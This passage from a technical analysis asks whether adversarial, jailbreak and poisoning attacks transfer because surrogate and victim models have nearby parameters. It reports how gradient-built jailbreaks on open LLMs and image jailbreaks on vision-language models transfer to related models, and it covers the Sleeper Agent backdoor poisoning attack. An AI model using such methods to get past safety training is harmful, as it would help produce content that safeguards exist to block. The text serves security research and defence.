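We calculated the worst-direction and predicted columns from the figures of Gubri and colleagues. The worst-direction term is βr²/2 with the largest eigenvalue in place of β, so for the ordinary model it is 558 × 100²/2, or 2.79 million. A model that gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels the same probability has a loss of only 6.91, so a bound with a term this large places no useful limit on the loss.

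For a random direction, the gradient term averages to zero, since the direction is as likely to point uphill as downhill. The prediction uses the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. A random direction has only a tiny component along each eigenvector, so the average curvature over all directions is the trace divided by the number of parameters, about 25.6 million for a ResNet-50. For the ordinary model, this average is 0.00064, and the curvature along the sharpest direction is almost 900,000 times as large.

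These predictions are surprisingly good for such a long move, and they rank the three models correctly. They are too low for the ordinary ResNet-50, which loses roughly everything it has learned by a distance of 100. Its curvature presumably changes along the way, and a standard Hessian calculation ignores the jumps in the gradient where ReLU units switch on or off.

The direction makes a similar difference to the permissible radius. To keep the curvature term below 1 for the ordinary model, r must stay below 0.06 in the worst direction but can reach 56 in a typical one. An attacker cannot assume the larger radius, because the loss barriers between separately trained networks show that the victim does not lie in a random direction from the surrogate. Both figures are also for the ordinary loss, and the attack loss on an altered image could have quite different curvature.

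### Changing the sharpness without changing the model

Sharpness depends on a network's parameters, and different parameters can represent the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the symmetries of ReLU networks to build equivalent models with arbitrarily sharper minima. They were criticising the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data, but their argument also applies to the proximity bound.

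Take a network with output v·max(0, wx) and attack loss (1 − f)²/2, where f is the output for the input x = 1. When w = v = 1, the attack loss is zero and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is w² + v² = 2. Multiplying w by 100 and dividing v by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but raises the eigenvalue to about 10,000. At a radius of 0.05, the curvature term rises from 0.0025 to 12.5.

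Reordering hidden units or rotating embeddings has no such effect, because these symmetries preserve distances in parameter space. The penalty on embedding lengths also largely prevents the problem in the recommender's surrogate. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual units in a neural network can change even some flatness measures designed to allow for rescaling.

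Ordinary training tends to keep a unit's incoming and outgoing weights balanced, so comparing similarly trained networks can still be informative. But batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 contains, can distort the comparison. It brings a layer's activations to a standard scale, which cancels any change in the overall scale of the weights before it. Doubling those weights would divide the curvature with respect to them by four and leave the outputs the same. If Gubri and colleagues' extra training made the weights larger, this would account for part of the lower sharpness they measured.

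### A bound that ignores rescaling

One answer is to replace the distance between parameters with a quantity that rescaling cannot change. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) does this using the paths through a network. A path starts at an input or at a hidden unit's bias and follows connections to an output. Its value is the product of the weights along it, multiplied by the bias if it starts at one. Rescaling a unit multiplies one factor in this product and divides another by the same number, so the value stays the same.

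If Φ(θ) is the list of all path values, their bound is

‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in the input. It holds for every input, as long as no parameter is positive in one model and negative in the other. In the small example above, the only path has the value wv, so the bound correctly gives a difference of zero between (1, 1) and (100, 0.01).

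This bound limits the difference in outputs and needs no smoothness. Bounding the difference in attack loss also requires a limit on how fast that loss changes with the outputs. For the usual classification loss, the rate is at most √2, so the loss of an evasion attack can differ by at most √2 times the right-hand side.

The older bounds that Gonon and colleagues improve on cover only plain fully connected networks. For such a network with 10 layers of 100 units, inputs no larger than 1, and absolute weights into each unit that add up to at most 2, the older bound is 517 million times the largest difference between two corresponding parameters. The path bound is at most 51 million times that difference and may be far smaller. It also covers convolutional networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, but not the attention mechanism in transformers.

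The condition on signs is a serious obstacle for two separately trained networks. Suppose one network has weights (1, 1) along its only path and another has (−1, −1). Both path values are 1, so the formula gives a difference of zero. But the first network outputs max(0, x) and the second outputs −max(0, −x), which differ for every input except zero.

We can work around this by going through a third network, in which every weight whose sign differs between the two models is zero. The bound applies to each step, from the first model to the third network and from there to the second model. But if half of the signs differ at random, only about one in 260,000 paths through 18 layers keeps all its weights. Nearly all path values in the third network are therefore zero, and the combined bound is about as large as the sum of all absolute path values in the two models.

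In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) computed this sum for a standard ResNet-18 and found 1.3 × 10³⁰. For deeper ResNets, it overflowed their number format. The sum adds the absolute values of all paths, although a real input activates only some of them, and their positive and negative values partly cancel. Removing weights reduced the sum to about 10¹⁷, which is still far too large for a useful bound. The square root of the sum of squared path values is only about 250 for the same ResNet-18, but the path bound uses the sum of absolute values.

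Gonon and colleagues show that the path bound can hold with equality, using networks in which only one path has any nonzero weights, so their formula cannot be improved for all networks at once. This does not show that the bound is tight for trained networks. If a change to a ResNet-18 altered only one part in 10²⁰ of its total path value, the bound would still allow the outputs to change by 13 billion.

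Even so, the bound proved useful for pruning, which removes weights from a trained network. Gonon and colleagues removed the weights that contribute least to the sum of absolute path values, then retrained the network. With 80% of its weights removed this way, a ResNet-18 reached 66.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 66.5% when they removed the smallest weights instead. When they randomly rescaled the network before pruning, accuracy stayed at 66.0% with the path method but fell to 15.8% when they removed the smallest weights.

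### False, vacuous and loose bounds

A bound is guaranteed only if its premises hold, and it may be false if one fails. A premise fails when we use the curvature at the surrogate for a ReLU network whose units switch between the surrogate and the victim, or when we compare path values between networks with opposite signs. The result may then be small even when the victim's loss is high.

A vacuous bound is true but too high to rule anything out. Two examples are the sum of path values in a ResNet-18 and the curvature term for distant recommenders. The attack may well transfer in such cases, but the bound gives no reason to expect it.

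A bound can also rank attacks correctly even when it is too loose to guarantee success. In the pruning experiment, the ranking of the weights mattered, not the size of the bound. The proximity bound might work the same way. If two attacks share the same r and β, the curvature term is the same for both, so the attacker only has to compare A(θ_s) + r‖∇A(θ_s)‖.

This comparison still depends on the radius. Suppose one attack has a surrogate loss of 0.2 and a gradient of length 0.5, and another has a loss of 0.3 and a gradient of length 0.1. The first has the smaller bound only when r is below 0.25. Two poisoning attacks may also have different values of β, since each leads to a different trained surrogate. The ranking therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the parameter-noise tests of Chen, Feng and colleagues gave mixed results.

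Even an accurate bound on the loss may not determine whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the attack loss is again minus the logarithm of the target label's probability, but the classifier has 1,000 labels. A loss below 0.693 still guarantees success. A loss above 6.91 guarantees failure, because the target label's probability is then less than one in a thousand and some other label must be more likely. Between these values, success depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels. An attack can succeed when the target label has a probability of 1% (a loss of 4.6) and fail when it has a probability of 49% (a loss of 0.71).

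In the recommender attack, the attack loss sums over all users, but success depends on how many of them see a promoted film near the top of their list. Suppose the loss for one film starts at 8 for each of 100 users. One attack reduces it to 7.5 for everyone, which might move the film from the bottom of each list to the middle. Another reduces it to 3 for ten users and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss is 7.5 in both cases. A loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of 5%, and at most 20 films can be that likely for the same user. The second attack therefore puts the film in the top 20 for ten users, while the first may not do so for anyone.

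## Does transfer rise as models get closer?

If attacks transfer because the surrogate's and victim's parameters are close together, they should transfer less the farther apart those parameters are. Many experiments vary how the two models are related, but few report the distance between their parameters. We can still roughly order these experiments by how much training history the models share, from two checkpoints of one training run to two models that share only a task.

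### Checkpoints and variants of one model

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these relations with the same attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with harmful requests it should refuse. The vision-language models in the study join an image encoder to a language model through a small network called the connector. The attacker adjusts the pixels of one image until the model gives harmful answers to a whole set of requests. A separate language model scores how harmful and how useful the answers are.

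They first made an image to attack a model that had trained for one epoch (one pass through its training data), and the attack scored about 87.5%. They then tested the image on later checkpoints from the same run. It worked best at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs and less well at 2. At 3 epochs the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack, so two more passes through the same data had removed about five sixths of the effect.

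Another test used four models that started from the same encoder, language model and random connector. One was trained on a single dataset, and the others on that dataset plus one or two more. An image optimised on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. These rises were between a third and three fifths of the rise on the first model.

Another model started from the same point but was trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together. The image did not transfer to it at all. The connector has only a small share of the parameters, so a difference that begins there can affect transfer much more than its size suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the way image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

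These results support the proximity argument, because the attack transferred only between models with a common starting point and weakened as training continued. But they also suggest that proximity helps only when models are very close. All of these models are built from the same pretrained encoder and language model, and fine-tuned models usually stay much closer to each other than independently trained ones do. If two extra epochs or a different training schedule can stop an attack from transferring, then even models this closely related can be too far apart for transfer.

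The attacker can compensate by using more surrogates. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on eight of nine closely related models at once, the image worked almost as well as possible on the ninth, except when the ninth was the two-stage model. They call the models "highly similar" but acknowledge having no mathematical definition of this similarity.

### Fine-tuned descendants of a public model

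Companies often take an open language model, fine-tune it on private data and deploy the result. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how well an attacker who has only the open model can attack the fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned eight open chat models on five datasets each, covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. They then tested GCG, a standard attack that appends text to a harmful request and uses gradients to improve that text.

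The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded on the descendants. In the last column, the attacker optimised the string on two relatives, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B (a fine-tuned Llama 2).

| Open model | Attack built on the descendant itself | Attack built on the open model | Attack built on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
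| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

An attacker with only the open model succeeds against its descendant between a third and a little over half as often as one with direct access to the descendant. With direct access, GCG succeeds about as often on the descendants as on the open models, so fine-tuning changed which strings work but did not make the models harder to attack.

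The last column shows the effect of ancestry. The attack built on the two relatives of Llama 2 7B works far better on other descendants of that model than on anything else. It almost never works on descendants of Llama 2 13B, which comes from the same developer and model series but has separately trained parameters.

Tan and colleagues also tried to predict which attacks would transfer. They ran the attack prompts through the open model, recorded its internal activations, and trained a linear classifier to recognise the prompts that also worked on several descendants. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier's predictions for a descendant it had not seen were about 75% accurate when it used activations from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards. This held even when the new descendant had trained on mathematics and the others had not. (By their definition, a prompt that fails on the open model also counts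 as failing to transfer, so part of the accuracy may come from recognising those failures.)

They then built a new attack that steers the prompt's activations in the direction the classifier associates with transfer. It succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests, depending on the open model. For all eight models, it succeeded more often than GCG did with direct access to the descendant.

The distance between an open model and its descendant is the same for every prompt, so it cannot explain why some prompts transfer and others do not. Two other quantities in the proximity bound do vary by prompt: the attack loss on the surrogate and the length of that loss's gradient with respect to the parameters. The classifier may be detecting something related to these. If the gradient's length predicted transfer as well as the classifier does, that would be good evidence for the proximity argument.

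Distance from the open model seems to matter little within the range of ordinary fine-tuning. When Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of epochs for one descendant, the new attack's success rate hardly changed. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, here with about 0.06% as many parameters as the model. The attack succeeded on an average of 77% of requests with LoRA and 75% with full fine-tuning. Adding reinforcement learning from human feedback after full fine-tuning lowered the average to 67%, and the rate fell for all eight models. Greater distance could explain the drop, but this kind of training also shapes a model's answers directly and may have strengthened its refusals.

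### Different random seeds

Measurements by Fort and colleagues suggest that networks differing only in their random starting weights all end up about equally far apart. If distance decided whether an attack transfers, an attack built on one such network should work on nearly all of the others or nearly none.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained a VGG-19 surrogate on CIFAR-10 and 100 victims that differed from it only in their initial weights. They altered each of 100 images in 100 ways. On average, an altered image fooled 36% of the victims, and 23% of the victims gave it the same wrong label as the surrogate. These rates are low partly because the attack stops just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, so it fails if the victim's boundary is slightly further away.

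They then trained a second surrogate and repeated the attack with the same settings. In 80% of the matching pairs of altered images, one from each surrogate, both images transferred or neither did. But much of this agreement came from images that fooled no victim. Without those images, agreement fell to 27%, or 14% when the victim also had to give the surrogate's wrong label.

Changing only the surrogate's seed changes which attacks transfer. The only property of the victim that the proximity bound uses is its distance from the surrogate. The bound is therefore the same for 100 victims at the same distance, and the attacker cannot use it to predict which of them a particular image will fool.

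The transfer rate between seeds also depends on the networks' size and training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is an early study of adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images to make it more robust. It reports that attacks transfer less between differently initialised networks when the networks are larger or train against a stronger attack. Wide networks are also the easiest to connect by a low-loss path after matching their hidden units. If this kind of closeness governed transfer, attacks should transfer more easily between wider networks.

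Transfer may even begin before the networks have learned anything useful. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks from different random weights and on different batches of images. After each training step, he measured the angle between the directions in which attacks on the two networks would change the same image. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values are almost exactly at right angles, and the smallest angle among 100,000 random pairs was 85.29 degrees. For two fully connected networks learning to tell cats from dogs, the average angle fell from about 90 degrees to less than 40 after a single step, while both networks were still 50% accurate.

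BenShmuel attributes this to the first update, which changes the first-layer weights of all units in both networks along similar directions. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step changes each weight by about 0.01. Under a common default initialisation, the starting weights in a layer with 3,072 inputs are about this large, so one step can largely determine their direction.

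However, the measurements ignore sign, so an angle of 150 degrees counts as 30. An attack direction that fools one network could then make the other more confident in the correct answer. Two units' weights can also count as aligned when they point in opposite directions and are far apart. The early alignment therefore doesn't prove that attacks transfer, and it isn't evidence that the networks have moved close together.

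The learning rate can have a lasting effect on the angles between attack directions. BenShmuel trained convolutional networks to distinguish aeroplanes from cars at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. Accuracy was similar at both rates, but the angles still differed greatly at the end of training. A transfer experiment can therefore give different results for the same architecture and data if the learning rate changes.

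### Different architectures and starting models

The image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues hardly transferred outside the family of closely related models, even when the surrogate and the victim shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no other model. It took about as many steps to build as an attack on a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image has so many adjustable pixel values that the attack can exploit details peculiar to the models it was built on, though the geometry of the models' internal representations may also be responsible.

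In contrast, Nie and colleagues' attacks usually transferred from CLIP to commercial multimodal models. These attacks only have to make one image look like another to the victim model, while an image jailbreak has to change how the model responds to a wide range of requests. The attacker's goal can therefore matter more than how closely the models are related.

Text jailbreaks can also transfer between model families. When Tan and colleagues built their new attack on one open model and tested it on descendants of another, it often succeeded more than 60% of the time. The attack usually worked better on descendants of the model it was built on, but there were exceptions. For example, the attack built on Qwen 7B worked better on descendants of DeepSeek 7B than on those of Qwen 7B.

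Attacks can transfer better to a model that is further from the surrogate. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Katzir and Elovici built attacks on a convolutional network and tested them on 100 networks of the same design and on 100 random forests, which classify an image by combining the outputs of many decision trees. The average altered image fooled only 8% of the networks but 74% of the random forests. A random forest may change its answer after almost any alteration of this size, and ruling this out would require a comparison with random noise. In any case, the transfer rate depends on how fragile the victim is as well as on how close it is to the surrogate.

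### Poisoned training data

Poisoning attacks give a clearer contrast because the victim may keep some of the surrogate's parameters unchanged. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compares several attacks that slightly alter some training images so that the victim gives one particular test image the attacker's chosen label.

In the transfer-learning test, the victim uses a feature extractor, a network already trained on other images that turns each new image into a list of numbers called features. The developer freezes the extractor and trains only a final linear layer. If the attacker has the same extractor, the surrogate and the victim can differ only in the parameters of that layer. The training loss is also convex in the layer's weights, so this setting nearly satisfies the second premise of the proximity argument.

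They also tested extractors with other architectures and victims trained from random weights on the poisoned data. The table shows how often three of the attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Attack and dataset | Same extractor | Extractor of another architecture | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision, CIFAR-10 | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
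| Feature Collision, TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope, TinyImageNet | 100.0% | 10.5% | 44.0% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |
| Witches' Brew, TinyImageNet | not tested | not tested | 32.0% |

Feature Collision gives the altered training images almost the same features as the test image, so the final layer treats them alike. Bullseye Polytope, a later attack, also works through features. Both depend on the feature extractor, and a network with different parameters may give the same images quite different features. The sharp fall between the first two columns is therefore to be expected from attacks of this type.

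In the last column, success on TinyImageNet rises instead of falling further. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials when the victim trained from scratch, compared with 10.5% when it used an existing extractor of another architecture. The from-scratch victim had the same architecture as the attacker's model, VGG-16, while the CIFAR-10 test averaged over three architectures. A shared architecture may therefore help even when the victim starts from new random weights, although the 44% comes from only 25 trials.

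Transfer also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with victims trained from scratch, Witches' Brew, which matches training gradients instead of features, succeeded in 26% of trials, while Bullseye Polytope almost always failed. Other poisoning attacks may therefore transfer at a distance where one attack fails.

### Separating distance from similar behaviour

Models that share a training history tend to have similar parameters, produce similar outputs and process inputs in similar ways internally. Where transfer falls as models become less closely related, a loss of any of these similarities could explain it. Experiments that vary only how much history the models share cannot separate these explanations.

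An experimenter can separate the effect of similar parameters from the effect of similar outputs by using a symmetry of the victim, which is a change to its parameters that leaves its outputs the same. The experimenter would craft a set of attacks on the surrogate, test them on the victim and record the distance between the two models' parameters. They would then reorder or rescale the victim's hidden units in a way that preserves its outputs, which can greatly increase the distance, and test the same attacks again.

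We know without running the experiment that exactly the same evasion attacks succeed. Raw parameter distance therefore has no effect of its own on transfer. Any correlation between the two must come from something that usually accompanies a small distance.

Tan and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but to test a defence they propose, in which a company secretly transforms the open model before fine-tuning it. The transformation reorders hidden units and rescales weights inside the attention layers without changing the model's outputs. The defence reduced their attack's success rate from 62.6–89.0% to 16.4–33.8%, and the fine-tuned models performed their ordinary tasks as well as they did without it.

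An attack's success depends only on the victim's outputs, so the defended models must have ended up responding differently to the attack prompts. Distance itself may not have prevented transfer, because the company fine-tunes the model after the transformation, and the transformation can change what fine-tuning does.

Reordering the hidden units cannot have caused this difference. Gradient descent and Adam apply the same rule to every parameter, so fine-tuning a reordered model gives the same fine-tuned model, reordered, apart from rounding errors. Rescaling, however, can make the same fine-tuning data lead to quite different models. In the earlier ReLU network with two weights, w and v, rescaling raised w² + v² from 2 to about 10,000, and a small gradient-descent step changes that network's output in proportion to this sum.

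A cleaner version of the experiment would apply the transformation after fine-tuning. The distance from the open model would again increase, but the attack would succeed exactly as often as it does without the defence.

This test rules out raw distance as a cause, but not aligned distance, which a symmetry leaves unchanged. To test aligned distance, an experimenter could move copies of the surrogate by the same small distance in different directions, some that hardly affect the outputs on ordinary inputs and others that affect them strongly. If distance determines transfer, attacks should transfer about equally well to all the copies. The opposite test uses models that behave alike but do not share parameters.

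### Copies that share answers but not parameters

Research on model theft provides models of this kind. To check whether another company's system is a copy of their model, owners can look for inputs on which only the original and its copies give a particular answer. For language models, *TRAP* (2024) proposes an optimised string of text that makes one model give a fixed number when asked for a random one. Other models should still answer at random, so the method depends on the string not transferring to unrelated models.

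*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) looks for altered images that transfer to copies of an image classifier but not to independently trained models. The original classifier, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, serves as the surrogate here, and the copies are the victims. Each copy is a new network trained from scratch on labels supplied by the original classifier, while the independent models were trained on the true labels.

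Lukas and colleagues optimised the altered images on 18 copies and 18 independent models, then tested them on new models of both kinds. With the smallest permitted change to the images, the new copies gave an average of 85% of the altered images the intended wrong label, compared with 42% for the new independent models. With the largest permitted change, the rates were 98% and 75%. Because they selected the images to separate the two groups, these figures do not measure how often an ordinary attack would transfer to a copy.

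The copies received only the original's answers, not its parameters, yet they also acquired some of its weaknesses. This happened even when the copies were DenseNet or VGG networks, for which parameter distance from a ResNet-20 is undefined. Copies trained on images from another dataset, CINIC, reproduced the wrong labels more often than copies trained on CIFAR-10, although they were slightly less accurate. Similar answers can therefore increase transfer even when the parameters are not close.

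But similar answers on ordinary images do not guarantee transfer. When Lukas and colleagues used adversarial training to copy a model, the copies were 89.75% accurate on ordinary test images, compared with 89.30% for the original. Yet an average of only 15% of the altered images received the intended wrong label at one of the smaller permitted changes.

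## What the success of parameter-perturbing attacks shows

Some attackers change the surrogate's parameters while they optimise an attack, so that the attack has to work on many slightly different models. Attacks built this way transfer better than the attacks they extend, even to victims with other architectures. Xie and colleagues use the proximity argument to explain why their attack transfers better. If they are right, the improvement is indirect evidence that victims lie close to the surrogate.

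These attacks all repeat the same two steps. The attacker moves the surrogate's parameters to a new point, then changes the fake data or the pixels to lower the attack loss there. The attacker sends the victim only the finished attack.

The methods differ mainly in where they move the parameters. Xie et al. and He et al. take one short step in the direction that raises the attack loss fastest. Gubri et al. add random noise to the parameters, or continue training the surrogate and use the intermediate models. Chen et al. train the surrogate to resist the current version of the attack.

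### Fake users and five recommenders

Xie and colleagues added the parameter step to five existing attacks and tested them on MovieLens-1M, Gowalla (a record of places people visited) and an Amazon book dataset. In each of ten runs, the attacker promoted five randomly chosen items, with 1% as many fake users as real ones. The surrogate was WRMF. The victims were a retrained WRMF, BPR, LightGCN, and SGL and SimGCL, two variants of LightGCN that add a second training task.

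For MovieLens-1M, the table gives the hit rate, which is the share of real users with at least one promoted film in their top twenty. The existing attack in the table is RevAdv.

| Victim | No attack | Existing attack | With parameter step | Rise over existing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.0614 | 0.0743 | 0.0783 | 5% |
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0434 | 30% |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0642 | 31% |
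| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0229 | 17% |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0234 | 15% |

Measured as the rise above the clean hit rate, the attack's effect grew from 0.0039 to 0.0140 on BPR and from 0.0074 to 0.0225 on LightGCN, so the parameter step roughly tripled both. The spread between runs was only 0.002 to 0.003 for these results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (In their text, Xie and colleagues credit the step with gains of 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF. Those figures compare the full attack with no attack.)

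The hit rate rose in all 75 combinations of attack, victim and dataset, but the effects are small in absolute terms. On the Amazon data, the step raised RevAdv's hit rate on LightGCN from 0.170% to 0.188%, which is nine or ten more users out of 52,643.

The experiment also gives some evidence that attacks overfit their surrogate by exploiting details that other models lack. When Xie and colleagues used LightGCN as the surrogate for RevAdv, the hit rate rose from 0.0491 to 0.0532 on LightGCN but fell from 0.0333 to 0.0311 on BPR and from 0.0743 to 0.0703 on WRMF. They suggest that the fake data had adapted to LightGCN's graph averaging.

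Adding the parameter step to this version helped on every victim, but some of the figures look wrong. The average hit rates after the step are identical for both surrogates, at 0.0783 on WRMF and 0.0434 on BPR. The clean hit rate for SimGCL, which should not depend on the surrogate, is 0.0152 in one set of results and 0.0242 in the other.

The gain also depends on the radius. At 0.005 the attack behaved much like RevAdv without the step, and towards 0.2 it weakened again.

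Xie and colleagues plotted the attack loss around the surrogate to show that their method flattens it. They drew two random directions with a standard normal entry for every parameter, and moved the surrogate's parameters by up to ten times each direction. Even if each of the 9,246 embeddings were a single number, the nearest point on their grid would be about 72 from the surrogate. That is more than 1,400 times the radius of 0.05 within which the attack searched for the worst model. The plotted surface is smoother with their method, but all of it lies outside that radius.

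### Poisoned images and changes in training

He and colleagues added the same kind of step to attacks on image classifiers, including Witches' Brew, a gradient-matching attack that targets a single test image. Using a ResNet-18 surrogate, the attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing pixel values by at most 16 of 255 levels. The victim then trained from new random weights on the altered data. The parameter step raised the attack's success rate from 72.9% to 80.1%. On CIFAR-100, with changes of at most 8 levels, the rate rose from 62.1% to 86.8%.

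The step also helped when the victim was trained differently. Success on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.2% to 85.4% with the Adam optimiser, and from 58.4% to 65.5% with Mix-Up, which trains on blends of two images. The next table shows results for victims with another architecture, both for Witches' Brew and for a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent.

| Victim | Witches' Brew | With parameter step | Sleeper Agent | With parameter step |
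|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 75.2% | 30.2% | 37.6% |
| VGG-11 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 31.9% | 37.4% |
| ViT | 36.2% | 41.5% | 24.7% | 26.3% |

For Witches' Brew, the step added between 5 and 7 percentage points on every architecture. It recovered little of what the attack lost when the architecture changed, since success on ViT was still only about half of that on ResNet-18. Single comparisons are uncertain, because the standard errors for Witches' Brew are often around 3 points, but the gain appeared in every setting. (The level for VGG-11 is also uncertain. Another comparison by He and colleagues, apparently with the same settings, gives 85.8% for Sleeper Agent and 94.3% with the step.)

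An older way to prepare for an unknown victim is to build the attack on several surrogates with different architectures or initial weights. He and colleagues report that the parameter step alone beat small ensembles of this kind and roughly matched larger ones in much less time. With the parameter step and one surrogate, Witches' Brew succeeded in 80.0% of cases and took 157 seconds to build. Combining the step with eight initialisations raised the success rate to 86.2% and the build time to 1,380 seconds, while combining it with eight architectures raised them to 87.1% and 1,562 seconds.

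Attack success rose steadily as He and colleagues increased the number of surrogate initialisations from one to two, four and eight. The added networks should hardly have helped if shifted copies of one surrogate were good substitutes for networks with other initial weights.

### Random noise and further training

Gubri and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with a ResNet-50 surrogate. They used 2,000 images that all eight victims classified correctly and changed no pixel by more than 4 of 255 levels. Each attack took 50 gradient steps and used one model's gradient at each step, so the methods in the table needed the same number of gradient computations. One victim was also a ResNet-50, but it was trained separately from the surrogate.

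| How the attacker used the surrogate | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.3% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| New random noise in the weights at each step | 60.6% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| Average of the models from further training | 84.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| All the models from further training, in turn | 95.4% | 67.8% | 25.3% |
| Unchanged weights, image randomly resized | 75.0% | 39.7% | 15.2% |

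The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 for each of the network's 25.6 million weights, which moved the parameters by a distance of about 25. For the further training, Gubri and colleagues ran ten more epochs at a constant high learning rate and saved the weights four times per epoch, giving 40 models. Together, these models are a much better surrogate than the original network, although they classify only 70.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the original's 76.1%.

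The method in the last row is a useful comparison because it doesn't change the parameters. It randomly resizes the image during the attack, which increased transfer more than random weight noise did on all eight victims.

Gubri and colleagues then tested whether the useful variation among the 40 models is specific to one network. They repeated the further training on an independently trained ResNet-50 and computed how each of its 40 models deviated from their average. They added these deviations to the average of the first network's models and used the results as surrogates. Attacks from these surrogates succeeded 94.3% of the time on the ResNet-50 victim, compared with 95.4% for the first network's own deviations and 90.4% for random noise. On Inception v3, the rates were 18.7%, 25.4% and 13.4%, in the same order.

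The borrowed deviations also helped an ordinary network that had no further training. When Gubri and colleagues applied them at half size, attack success on ResNet-50 rose to 73.3%, about 12 points higher than with random noise. At full size, the deviations moved the network out of the region where it classifies well, and success fell sharply.

### Training the surrogate against the attack

In each of ten rounds, Chen and colleagues first change the surrogate's parameters so that it classifies both the original and the altered image more reliably, then change the altered image's pixels to fool the adjusted surrogate. For the pixel changes, they average gradients from 20 random points around the altered image, as the earlier attack PGN does with a fixed surrogate. They restore the surrogate's original parameters once the image is finished.

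All methods in the comparison could change pixels by up to 16 of 255 levels. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the new attack succeeded more often than PGN on VGG-16 (84.6% versus 80.2%), Inception v3 (79.1% versus 75.3%) and the transformer ViT-B/16 (59.0% versus 49.2%). The gain in percentage points was larger on transformers, but there was also more room for improvement there. Relative to PGN, the new attack cut failures by 15% on Inception v3 and 19% on ViT-B/16.

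The advantage depends on the surrogate. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Chen and colleagues' attack fooled ViT-B/16 on 39.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for NCS, another method that samples points around the image. Against ResNet-101, their attack did slightly worse than NCS, at 55.3% compared with 56.8%.

To isolate the effect of the weight changes, they added only these to attacks that had neither the sampling nor the changing surrogate. For SIM, which computes gradients on copies of the image with scaled pixel values, success on ViT-B/16 rose from 18.6% to 31.6%. For DIM, which randomly resizes the image, it rose from 23.7% to 27.9%. Changing the weights helps by itself, but sampling around the image can help more. PGN, which samples this way without changing any weights, fooled ViT-B/16 on 49.2% of images, compared with 11.7% for a plain momentum attack, which does neither.

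In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) also adjust a ResNet-50 surrogate during the attack, restoring its weights for each new batch of images so that the changes do not accumulate. They report a gain of 26.2% in success rate over 16 existing attacks on ten ImageNet victims, including three transformers. But their method also learns a good starting point for the pixel changes, using feedback from a second model, Inception v3, so we cannot tell from the total gain how much the weight changes contribute.

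### Do the perturbed models reach the victims?

Xie and colleagues infer transfer from closeness between the surrogate and the victim. Their proposition does not establish the converse, so we cannot conclude from better transfer that the victim is close to the surrogate. The distances between the models are also evidence against that conclusion.

In the recommender experiments, the shifted surrogate lies 0.05 from the original, while a separately initialised victim typically lies about 136 away if the embeddings have unit length. For ResNet-18, He and colleagues also use a radius of 0.05. Ito and colleagues measured a distance of 661 between two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, even after matching their hidden units. Chen and colleagues update the surrogate's weights ten times with a learning rate of 0.002, which would move it by at most 0.2 if each gradient had a length of 10.

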